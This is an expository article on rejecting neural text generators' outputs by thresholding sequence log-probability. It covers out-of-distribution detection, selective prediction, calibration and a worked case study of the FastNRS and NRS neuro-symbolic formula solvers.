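# Rejecting a generator's output when its sequence log-probability is low: out-of-distribution inputs, thresholds and selective prediction

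## Background: token probabilities, confidence and the option to abstain

Neural text generators, such as those used for machine translation, automatic summaries and chatbots, write their output one token (a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token it could write next. The probability it assigns to the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. The logarithm of that product, the sequence log-probability, can serve as a confidence score, where zero means full confidence and lower values mean less. A system that uses this score to reject outputs discards any that score below a fixed threshold.

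Rejecting outputs with low sequence log-probability assumes that a low score indicates either an input unlike the training data or a wrong output. The two are easy to confuse because unfamiliar inputs often lead to wrong outputs, but a score can be good at detecting one and poor at detecting the other. C. K. Chow studied the option to abstain for character recognition in 1957, long before text generators.

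### From logits to the score

The last layer of the network produces one real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit from 2 to 4 increases that token's probability to 0.94. This steepness is one reason networks so often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

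An autoregressive generator repeats the computation at every step, each time taking into account the input x and the tokens it has already written. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole output y, as Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, write it:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|y₁, x) · … · p(y_T|y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

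Suppose a network that does arithmetic receives (15+5) and writes "2", "0" and an end marker, with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. The product of these probabilities is 0.684. Their natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051, which sum to −0.380, the logarithm of 0.684. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum because log(ab) = log a + log b, and it preserves the ranking of outputs because a larger number has a larger logarithm.

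Summing log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities avoids numerical underflow. An output of 1,100 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a joint probability of 2 to the power −1,100, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, but its natural logarithm is about −762. The sum tends to fall as outputs get longer, so many systems divide it by the number of tokens.

Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025), in *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, use this sum to decide whether a formula-simplifying system should accept a step of its own work. Their intuition is that the score reflects how far the input lies from the training distribution. But p(y|x) is the probability of the output given the input and doesn't include the probability of the input itself, so any link between a low score and an unfamiliar input must arise indirectly, through the network's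 behavior.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Researchers also loosely describe OOD inputs as near or far, depending on how much they differ from the training data. Ren and colleagues trained a summarizer on BBC news articles. For that summarizer, a CNN article is near OOD because it is still news but from a different publisher, while a transcript of casual chat is far OOD.

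The border between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is not sharp. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this by brightening the test photographs of an image classifier. At a brightness factor of 2, the classifier is still right on 80.4% of the photographs, down from 93.7%. Accuracy drops to 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at 4. These figures don't determine the factor at which the photographs become out-of-distribution.

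Whether an output is wrong is usually a clearer matter, and it is a separate one. The BBC summarizer can supply all four combinations:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A BBC article and a faithful summary | A BBC article and a summary that misstates the number of injured |
| Unfamiliar input | A CNN article and a faithful summary | A CNN article and the summary "All images are copyrighted" |

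Ren and colleagues report the last case as a common failure. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would discard the bottom row, including a good summary, while a perfect detector of errors would discard the right-hand column, so the two would agree on only two of the four cells.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a rejection rule by the errors it catches, and treat OOD detection as at most a proxy for that. This seems right for most uses, because the harm comes from wrong outputs. The two are equivalent when an input has no right answer. For example, if a program that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is shown a photograph of an airplane, any answer it gives is wrong, so detecting the unfamiliar input also detects the error.

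A model can also be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, so that more than one label fits. Classifiers were unsure about these familiar pictures, and this uncertainty separated the pictures from foreign ones only slightly better than guessing. The opposite failure appeared in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was 96.3% accurate on its own kind of data. A threshold that let through 95% of familiar inputs also let through over 95% of the inputs from one foreign dataset (SNLI) and over 92% from another (QNLI). The threshold failed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it is less clear that it failed to detect errors, at least for SNLI, which poses the same task with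 the same three answers, so many of those confident judgments may have been correct.

Making a system better at detecting unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at recognizing its own mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers that differed only in the training recipe. The one trained on spliced-together images was better at flagging handwritten digits as out-of-distribution, but worse at separating its mistakes from its correct answers on familiar images. They propose using two scores with separate thresholds, first to check whether the input is in-distribution and then to decide whether to trust the label. Thresholding only a generator's sequence log-probability uses one score for both decisions.

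### The option to abstain

Selective prediction means letting a model answer some inputs and abstain on the rest; when the output is text, Ren and colleagues call it selective generation. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f is the predictor and g is the acceptance rule. For a score s and a threshold τ, the rule is g(x) = 1 (answer) if s(x) ≥ τ, and g(x) = 0 (abstain) otherwise. Two quantities describe how the pair performs:

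coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[loss · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here E is the average over inputs, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On a test set, coverage is the fraction of inputs whose outputs are accepted, and selective risk is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong.

Conventions for the second formula differ. When a test set mixes in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, Li, Sha and colleagues count every accepted out-of-distribution input as an error. This makes sense for a classifier shown objects it has no label for, but for the BBC summarizer it would mean counting a faithful summary of a CNN article as an error.

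Where should the threshold go? Chow's answer, in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), starts from costs. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and a rejection c. If the chance of error on some input is e, answering costs e on average and rejecting costs c for certain, so the cheaper policy is:

reject when e > c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers the case c = 0.2, where the system should answer only when its best answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. Chances of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The same rule applies when costs are in money. If a wrong answer costs $50, a right one nothing and a human check $5, the system should hand over any case with more than a 10% chance of error. The rule is useful only when rejecting costs more than being right and less than being wrong.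 *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, points out that with two equally likely answers, c must also stay below 0.5, or guessing would have a lower expected cost than abstaining.

The harm from an error is often hard to quantify, but a user can still set a tolerable error rate. The system should then answer as many inputs as possible while keeping selective risk below that rate, for example 2%. Whether a threshold chosen on a finite sample can guarantee such a rate is a separate statistical question. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the full curve of achievable risk and coverage pairs, which they named the risk-coverage trade-off. At one end of the curve, the system answers every input and accepts the resulting error rate. At the other end, it must make no errors. They proved that even with linear classifiers and noise-free data, there are distributions on which the system can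 guarantee zero errors only by rejecting every input.

### Ranking outputs: a worked table

The table below illustrates the curves and summary numbers with ten invented outputs, listed from the highest score to the lowest. In each row, the last two columns give coverage and selective risk if the system accepts that output and all those above it.

| Output | Sequence log-probability | Probability | Input | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
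|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.98 | familiar | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.95 | familiar | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.90 | unfamiliar | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | −0.16 | 0.85 | familiar | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | −0.29 | 0.75 | familiar | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | −0.51 | 0.60 | unfamiliar | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | −0.92 | 0.40 | familiar | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | −1.20 | 0.30 | unfamiliar | wrong | 80% | 25% |
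| 9 | −1.90 | 0.15 | familiar | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | −3.00 | 0.05 | unfamiliar | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. A threshold of −1.0 accepts seven outputs, one of them wrong. Tightening it to −0.6 rejects output 7, a correct answer on a familiar input. This false rejection raises selective risk slightly, from 14% to 17%, because output 4, a confident error, is still accepted. Keeping risk below 10% requires rejecting output 4 and everything below it, which reduces coverage to 30%.

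AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a ranking in one number and needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. If right outputs count as positive, the six right and four wrong outputs make 24 pairs, and the right output scores higher in 21 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. If familiar inputs count as positive instead, the familiar input scores higher in 17 of 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. Because the same scores can give different AUROCs, a reported value is nearly useless unless the report states which cases count as positive.

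### The classifier's version of the score

A classifier picks one label from a single softmax, so the obvious confidence score is the probability of that label. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this maximum softmax probability as a baseline and tested separately how well it detects errors and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. OOD detection got its name from this paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The sequence log-probability extends the same idea to a series of softmaxes, one for each token.

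The baseline separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87% on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes. Its AUROC for separating handwritten digits from other images ranged from 85% for typeface characters to 99% for one kind of random noise. It did much worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, its AUROC for telling that text from weblogs was only 61%.

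### Why a good ranking need not be calibrated

A score is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that outputs given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. AUROC and the risk-coverage curve do not measure calibration, because both depend only on how the score ranks the outputs.

The probabilities in the table average 59% and six of the ten outputs are right, which is about as close a match as ten cases can show. Dividing every log-probability by ten raises the average probability to 93%, far above the actual accuracy, but doesn't change the order of the outputs, either AUROC or the risk-coverage curve. A threshold picked by looking at the scores moves from −1.0 to −0.1 and accepts the same seven outputs.

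Chow's rule performs worse with the inflated scores because it compares the probability itself with a threshold set by c, the loss for a rejection. With c = 0.2 and the original scores, it accepts the four outputs above 80%, one of them wrong, and rejects six, for a total loss of 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2. With the inflated scores it accepts nine, three of them wrong, and the loss rises to 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the general point that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A correct text can also have a very low probability. An article, for example, has many acceptable summaries that share the available probability, so p(y|x) can be tiny for each of them. We can read p(y|x) as the chance of being right only where a single output counts as correct, as in arithmetic.

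Real networks can also rank inputs well while being poorly calibrated. On MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the predicted probability separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 97%, even though the wrong answers had an average probability of 86%. Images of Gaussian noise averaged 91%, but the probability still separated them from digits with an AUROC of 90% because real digits generally scored higher.

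Recalibrating a model's probabilities does little to improve rejection. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that recalibration does not change accuracy at any level of coverage if it preserves the order of the scores. In their experiments, temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all logits by a constant, improved calibration but left selective accuracy largely unchanged. It can reorder a few cases because the softmax is not linear. Averaging five separately trained networks improved selective accuracy more because it changed the order of the cases more.

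A model can also estimate its overall success rate accurately but judge individual problems poorly. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained a language model to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had chosen to attempt every problem.

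## A worked case: how a modular formula solver rejects its own substitutions

The Fast Neural Rewriting System (FastNRS) simplifies a nested formula by repeatedly replacing a small part with its value until a single value remains. Before each replacement, it computes the sequence log-probability of the new value and skips the replacement if that log-probability is too low. Petruzzellis and colleagues designed the system to solve formulas more deeply nested than any in its training data. They tested it on logic, arithmetic, simple algebra and ListOps, a benchmark of nested minimum, maximum and sum operations on lists of digits.

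### The three modules

Consider the formula ((52×57)+(−74+77)). Two of its parts, (52×57) and (−74+77), contain only plain numbers, so a solver can evaluate them right away. Petruzzellis and colleagues call such parts leaf formulas. Intermediate results are taken modulo 100 to keep the numbers short, so the system should replace (52×57), which equals 2,964, with 64. It can replace the leaf formulas in any order and reach the same final value.

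FastNRS has three modules. The first, the Selector, is a transformer that labels each token of the formula as belonging to a leaf formula or not, and the system cuts out the marked stretches. The Selector's attention reaches only one token to either side in each layer, so in the four-layer arithmetic version, a token's label depends on at most four tokens before it and four after it. This is enough to recognize a leaf formula, and it makes the total length of the formula matter less. When Petruzzellis and colleagues widened the attention window, accuracy on deeply nested formulas fell.

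The Solver takes one fragment at a time and generates the fragment's value character by character. It is trained only on well-formed leaf formulas, paired with their values, and on finished values such as 67, paired with ω, a special symbol that marks the end of the computation.

The Combiner is a fixed rule with no learned parts. It computes the sequence log-probability of the Solver's output, c = Σ log p_i. If c is high enough, the Combiner replaces the fragment with the output. Otherwise it leaves the fragment unchanged.

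The Selector trains on formulas nested up to three deep, so a formula nested six deep is out-of-distribution for it. But a leaf formula correctly cut from that formula looks just like the Solver's training data. The Solver gets an unfamiliar kind of input only when the Selector cuts in the wrong place, so the threshold on the Solver's confidence is meant to catch the Selector's mistakes.

### One formula, pass by pass

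Suppose the Selector marks (−74+77) correctly but misses the "(52" in (52×57), so it extracts only "×57)". The table below shows the rest of the run. The scores are invented, and the threshold is −2, the value Petruzzellis and colleagues use for arithmetic.

| Pass | Formula at the start of the pass | Fragment | Solver's output | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ((52×57)+(−74+77)) | ×57) | 57 | −2.76 | rejected |
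| 1 | ((52×57)+(−74+77)) | (−74+77) | 3 | −0.04 | replaced |
| 2 | ((52×57)+3) | (52×57) | 64 | −0.29 | replaced |
| 3 | (64+3) | (64+3) | 67 | −0.05 | replaced |
| 4 | 67 | 67 | ω | not checked | run ends, answer 67 |

For the broken fragment, the Solver outputs "5", "7" and an end marker with probabilities 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60. This gives a score of −2.76, which is below the threshold. On the second pass, the Selector receives a shorter formula and cuts it correctly.

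The rejection only adds one extra pass. Selective prediction usually leaves a rejected input without an answer, but FastNRS can postpone the step because the order of replacements doesn't affect the result. If the system had accepted the fragment, the formula would have become ((52 57+(−74+77)), with two numbers side by side and an unclosed bracket, which none of the later steps is designed to repair.

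A smaller cutting mistake could be harder to catch. If the Selector misses only the opening bracket, it extracts 52×57), an unfamiliar input that differs from a valid leaf formula by one character. The Solver may well write 64, the right value for 52×57, with high confidence. But the substitution leaves the opening bracket behind, so the run ends with (67 instead of 67.

### The four thresholds

Petruzzellis and colleagues chose a threshold for each domain by looking at the distribution of the Solver's scores on training samples. The exponential of the threshold is the lowest joint probability the system accepts.

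| Domain | Threshold | Lowest accepted probability | Unique Solver training samples | Average repetitions per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.005 | 99.5% | 155 | 33,000 |
| Arithmetic | −2 | 13.5% | 30,510 | 1,700 |
| Algebra | −3 | 5% | 18,992 | 1,100 |
| ListOps | −6 | 0.25% | 22,158 | 230 |

The last column is the number of training steps times the batch size of 512, divided by the number of unique samples, using the published training settings.

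The paper doesn't explain why the thresholds differ so much. One plausible reason is that some Solvers learned their training samples more thoroughly than others, though this is an inference. The logic Solver was trained on each sample about 33,000 times on average, which is enough to memorize it, so nearly all of its scores are close to zero and even −0.01 is unusual. The number of repetitions per sample predicts the order of the thresholds, but the number of samples alone does not, because arithmetic has the most samples and only the second-strictest threshold. However, four domains are too few to establish a pattern, and the Solvers also differ in size and in the difficulty of their tasks.

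Output length is a poor explanation for the differences between thresholds. ListOps has the loosest threshold even though its answers are single digits, whereas the longest answers would be expected to have the loosest threshold because longer outputs tend to have lower summed log-probabilities.

The ListOps threshold is loose enough to accept a blind guess. If the Solver spread its probability evenly over the ten digits, any digit it wrote would have a log-probability of −2.3, far above the threshold of −6. The arithmetic threshold is stricter and would reject a blind guess among the 199 integers from −99 to 99, which has a log-probability of −5.3.

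In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic reasoning in large language models and neuro-symbolic architectures*, Petruzzellis (2024) plots the training scores used to choose these thresholds. The axes extend to about −0.007 for logic, −10 for ListOps and arithmetic, and −14 for algebra. All four thresholds are inside these ranges, so some valid training formulas probably score too low to pass. He doesn't report what proportion.

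The share could be larger for valid leaf formulas that the Solver has never seen. Three operations on two integers from −99 to 99 give 118,803 possible arithmetic leaf formulas, and the training set covers at most 26% of them. A threshold based only on training scores doesn't reflect the Solver's scores on the rest.

Indirect evidence suggests that this problem is small for logic. Petruzzellis and colleagues trained the Solver on 155 logic samples and held out 45. In their published examples, a formula nested L deep contains 2L − 1 operations, so one nested 12 deep has about 23. Most such formulas should therefore include at least one leaf formula that the Solver did not train on. If these unseen leaf formulas usually scored below −0.005, most runs would fail, but accuracy stayed consistently high at this depth.

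### The exact-match check in the earlier system

FastNRS succeeds the Neural Rewriting System (NRS), which Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2024) presented in *A Neural Rewriting System to Solve Algorithmic Problems*. NRS applies its checks to the Selector, one step before the Solver, and has no threshold on the Solver's confidence.

The NRS Selector reads the formula and writes out the last leaf formula in it, instead of labeling tokens. It can therefore write a leaf formula that appears nowhere in the input, a mistake that FastNRS cannot make. Given (12+(3−(4+5))), the Selector should write (4+5), but it might write (4+6).

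To guard against this, NRS samples up to 1,000 candidates for each step and computes each candidate's joint probability and agreement score. To compute the agreement score, the system slides the candidate along the formula, finds the position where the most tokens match, and divides the number of matches by the candidate's length. The candidate (4+6) matches the formula in four of its five characters, so its agreement score is 0.8. NRS discards every candidate with an agreement score below 1 and picks the remaining one with the highest joint probability. If no candidate matches exactly, the run stops and counts as a failure.

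Suppose the Selector gives (4+6) a probability of 0.5, (4+5) a probability of 0.3 and the fragment (3−(4 a probability of 0.02. The exact-match check removes (4+6) because it doesn't appear in the formula. The fragment (3−(4 does appear, so it passes the check even though it isn't a leaf formula. The solver picks (4+5) over the fragment only because (4+5) has a higher probability.

NRS places a weaker requirement on the confidence score than FastNRS does, because the score only has to rank candidates for the same formula. FastNRS compares scores from different fragments with one fixed threshold, so the scores must also be comparable across inputs.

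NRS also uses confidence to determine when a formula is too long to handle in one piece. Petruzzellis and colleagues plotted the Selector's average confidence against input length. Confidence stayed near its training level for formulas moderately longer than the longest training example, then dropped significantly for much longer ones. They set a length threshold T where the drop occurred, at 60 tokens for ListOps, 150 for arithmetic and 200 for algebra. They later changed these to 150 for ListOps and algebra and 125 for arithmetic, with no threshold for logic.

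For formulas of length T or more, NRS uses dynamic windowing. It gives the Selector the full formula, along with copies that have the first 5%, 10%, 15% and so on removed, up to 95%. It then compares the resulting candidates by agreement and confidence. Because the Selector's target is the last leaf formula, cutting from the front often leaves it intact. In the 2024 paper, the plot used to choose T came from the test formulas, which may make the reported accuracy slightly optimistic. The later paper used validation data.

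The drop with length supports the idea that joint probability falls as inputs move away from the training data. But the drop is an average, and it concerns the Selector, while the FastNRS threshold applies to the Solver. Confidence was also lower on very short arithmetic and algebra formulas, even though the training data included such formulas. Petruzzellis and colleagues suspect that the Selector was trained on too few of them, because there are far fewer distinct short formulas than long ones. If so, a low score can mean that an input is rare in the training data rather than out-of-distribution.

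With only 10 candidates per step, NRS made many errors on algebra and on deeply nested arithmetic and ListOps formulas. Using 100 or 1,000 candidates helped considerably, except on the most deeply nested arithmetic and algebra formulas, where windowing drastically reduced the number of errors.

### Accuracy, errors and speed

Petruzzellis and colleagues tested both systems on 100 formulas per nesting level, with twelve levels for logic and six for each of the other domains. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly. On formulas deeper than those in training, both systems were much more accurate than the Neural Data Router, a small transformer designed for this kind of task.

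Neither system is consistently more accurate. When trained separately on each domain, FastNRS did better than NRS on deeply nested arithmetic. With a single model for all four domains, NRS was slightly better overall. FastNRS trailed it by at most a few percentage points in logic and ListOps, and by somewhat more on certain arithmetic and algebra formulas. Differences of a few points mean little at this sample size, since an accuracy of 90% on 100 formulas has a standard error of three points. On the most deeply nested formulas, both systems matched or beat o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model that newer models have since overtaken.

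The difference in speed is much clearer. These are the times for the full test sets on one Nvidia A100 processor:

| Domain | NRS | FastNRS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16 min 57 s | 38 s | 27 times |
| ListOps | 8 h 24 min 30 s | 32 s | 946 times |
| Arithmetic | 7 h 59 min 30 s | 50 s | 575 times |
| Algebra | 14 h 16 min 48 s | 3 min 2 s | 282 times |

FastNRS can replace several leaf formulas per pass without needing hundreds of candidates to find each one. Its confidence check adds almost no work, because the Solver computes the token probabilities anyway.

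Petruzzellis and colleagues sort the errors into three types. In a "missing" error, the Selector's leaf formula isn't in the input. In a "malformed" error, the Selector's text is in the input but isn't a valid leaf formula. In a "solver" error, the leaf formula is valid but the Solver writes the wrong value. Most of the Selector's errors in NRS are missing errors. FastNRS has none, because it copies its fragments directly from the formula. Malformed errors are rare in both systems, so solver errors are the main type in FastNRS.

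Malformed errors may be rare in FastNRS because the Selector produces very few bad fragments, leaving the threshold little to reject. Petruzzellis and colleagues report that a well-tuned Selector makes few or no segmentation errors, even on formulas several tens of tokens longer than those in training.

Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports an ablation, meaning a run with the threshold removed or changed. They also don't report what share of malformed fragments the threshold rejects, or what share of valid leaf formulas it wrongly rejects. So their published results don't test the claim that the score identifies bad fragments with sufficient accuracy.

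The FastNRS results don't include even the share of runs that end without an answer. *A Hybrid System for Systematic Generalization in Simple Arithmetic Problems* (2023), which describes another modular arithmetic solver, reports the percentage of halted sequences for different numbers of outputs per input. The same figure for FastNRS would give its coverage, and the error rate among the remaining runs would give its selective risk. Accuracy alone gives neither, because it counts both halted runs and wrong answers as errors.

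A detection rate would be easy to measure, because leaf formulas in these domains follow a simple grammar and a few lines of code could check whether a fragment is valid. The same code could replace the threshold, and it would catch every malformed fragment without rejecting any valid one. Petruzzellis and colleagues have a reason not to do this, since they want the system to learn its rules from data rather than have a programmer write them. Still, a learned confidence score is more useful in tasks where no such exact check exists, and results on formulas may not carry over to those tasks.

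### Failure modes in the pseudocode

The published pseudocode allows several failures that the threshold either fails to prevent or causes. These are inferred from the algorithm, and Petruzzellis and colleagues report how often they occur only for wrong values.

If the Solver writes ω, the end-of-computation symbol, for any fragment, the system immediately returns the current formula as its answer without checking the score. Suppose the Selector marks only the number 57 in ((52×57)+(−74+77)). The Solver would probably write ω, because it has learned to do so whenever its input is a single value, and such inputs made up about half of its training batches. The system would then return the whole unsolved formula. A confidence check on ω wouldn't help, because a lone number is a familiar input and ω is the correct output for it. A better fix would be to accept ω only when the entire formula is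 a single value.

The threshold can also block a run by rejecting a valid leaf formula. If the Solver always writes the most probable character, that formula gets the same score on every pass, so it is rejected each time. The system solves the other parts until everything left depends on the rejected formula. It then completes a pass without making a replacement, and the run fails. If the Solver samples its characters instead, a later attempt might succeed.

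Even a low rate of such rejections would add up over a long formula. A formula nested six deep has 11 operations. If 1% of valid leaf formulas scored below the threshold, independently of one another, about 10% of formulas this deep would fail. Such failures may have been rare in practice, since Petruzzellis and colleagues report that FastNRS found at least one valid leaf formula in every pass, although finding a leaf formula doesn't guarantee that the Solver's value for it was accepted.

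This asymmetry may justify a loose threshold. Rejecting a badly cut fragment is useful because the Selector may cut it correctly on the next pass, but rejecting a doubtful value for a valid leaf formula achieves nothing if the Solver will only produce the same value again. If only accuracy matters, a value with a 14% chance of being right is better than certain failure, though it is worse for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

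Taken literally, the pseudocode also ends some runs too early. It uses a variable to record whether a pass has made a replacement, but it overwrites that variable after each fragment, so only the last fragment counts. If the rejected fragment in the worked example had come last instead of first, the run would have failed after the first pass, even though the system had just replaced (−74+77) with 3. According to the paper's text, a run stops only if no fragment has a high enough score, so this may be a mistake in the pseudocode that doesn't affect the actual program.

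FastNRS stops after one unsuccessful pass, which may be premature. The Selector encodes token positions with randomly drawn labels, so a second attempt at the same formula could produce a different cut. NRS uses this randomness to generate many candidates.

The most common failure is a wrong value with a high score. Suppose the Solver reads (52×57) and writes 74 with a joint probability of 0.8. The score is −0.22, well above the threshold of −2, so the formula becomes (74+3), a valid and familiar leaf formula. The Solver then correctly writes 77, and the later scores don't reveal the mistake.

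The system only writes values that pass the threshold, so every wrong value that enters a formula has passed it. The Solver therefore has to be very accurate on its own. If any wrong value spoils the final answer, the Solver must be right about 99% of the time at each step to solve 90% of formulas with 11 operations. A stricter threshold would make more runs fail, and it could prevent some wrong answers only if wrong values tend to score lower than right ones. Petruzzellis and colleagues don't report scores separately for right and wrong values.

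## Why confidence may or may not fall on unfamiliar inputs

The argument for treating a low sequence log-probability as a sign of an unfamiliar input has four steps:

1. Training raises p(y|x) on the input-output pairs in the training data.
2. Far from those pairs, nothing has taught the network to prefer one output to another.
3. The network therefore spreads its probability over many outputs.
4. Whatever it writes then has a low probability, so the score drops.

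Step 1 is true by construction, since training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log p(y|x) over the training pairs. The inference from step 2 to step 3 is weaker. The network uses the same weights for every input, so each adjustment that sharpens a prediction on a training pair also changes its predictions on inputs it has never received. Those changes could leave the network with low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, or they could make it assign high probability to an arbitrary output.

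### The score has no term for the input

The log-probability of an input and output together splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

Training a translator or summarizer on input-output pairs usually fits only p(y|x), the probability of an output y given an input x. For each input separately, these probabilities sum to 1 over all possible outputs, whether the input is a BBC article or a page of random characters. Training can therefore make the model more confident on familiar inputs without making it less confident on unfamiliar ones. A model of p(x), by contrast, must divide a total probability of 1 among all inputs, so it can make familiar inputs more probable only by making others less probable.

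Suppose a network rewrites dates in year-month-day form, and half of its training data comes from Britain and half from the United States. The probabilities below are invented.

| Input | Familiar? | Most probable output | Probability | Sequence log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2021 | yes | 2021-04-14 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 03/04/2021 | yes | 2021-04-03 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| zzz 14 April 2021 zzz | no | 2021-04-14 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
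| 31 February 2021 | no | 2021-02-31 | 0.90 | −0.11 |

Dates like 03/04/2021 are common in the training data, but this one means 3 April to a British writer and 4 March to an American one. A probability of 0.50 is therefore correct, and more training would only bring the network closer to it. The two unfamiliar inputs have obvious continuations because the network can rearrange their parts as usual. A threshold of −0.5 rejects only the familiar numeric date and accepts a date that doesn't exist.

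Real language models show part of this pattern. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) examines uncertainty scores for Gemma-3-12b-Instruct, an open model from Google. When a question had several valid answers, correct answers received higher uncertainty scores, which overlapped more with those of wrong answers. Underspecified questions had the opposite effect, because the model settled on one interpretation and answered confidently. So an ambiguous input lowers the sequence log-probability only if the network spreads its probability over the different readings. The date converter does this because its training data contains both readings.

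### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task itself, and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge that more information could supply. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of 50%, the same as for the coin. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word but not about the coin. The probabilities alone therefore can't show which kind of uncertainty produced them.

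One way to separate the two kinds is to compare many versions of a network that all fit the training data. If Θ stands for the weights, which vary from version to version, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction splits into two terms:

H(E[p(y|x, Θ)]) = E[H(p(y|x, Θ))] + I(Y; Θ)

H is entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 bits when the prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two outputs. The first term on the right is the spread within each version, averaged across versions, and counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term measures how much the versions disagree and counts as epistemic uncertainty.

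If two versions of the date converter both give 50% to each reading of 03/04/2021, their average prediction has 1 bit of entropy, all of it aleatoric. On an unfamiliar input, one version might be certain of one output and the other certain of a different one. Their average prediction would again have 1 bit of entropy, but all of it would be epistemic. Either network alone would show full confidence on that input.

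With a single network, the disagreement term is zero on every input, so the formula counts all of the network's uncertainty as aleatoric. That label is partly an artifact of the formula, because a network that hasn't learned an answer may still spread its probability. According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), a language model's output distribution tends to be more uniform when the model doesn't know the answer to a hard question.

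When an ambiguous input appears thousands of times in training, the loss is lowest if the network's probabilities match the observed frequencies, so training pushes the network toward the right amount of uncertainty. Training applies no such pressure on inputs that never appear. A single network's log-probability therefore mostly reflects ambiguity, and reflects lack of knowledge only if the network happens to generalize that way. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) lists published statements that go further and deny that softmax outputs can capture epistemic uncertainty at all. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that sequence log-likelihood alone can't separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge.

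### Confidence that grows with distance

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large class of classifiers becomes arbitrarily confident as inputs move far enough from the training data. Their theorem covers networks that use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes its logits in each region with a single linear formula plus a constant.

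A straight line drawn outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have the same linear formula in that region, the gap between the top logit and the rest keeps growing in almost every direction, and the softmax depends only on those gaps. If the logits of two classes start at zero and rise by 0.3 and 0.1 per unit of distance, the leading class has a probability of 0.55 at distance 1, 0.88 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 50. Hein and colleagues point out that neither a reject option nor temperature scaling catches these inputs.

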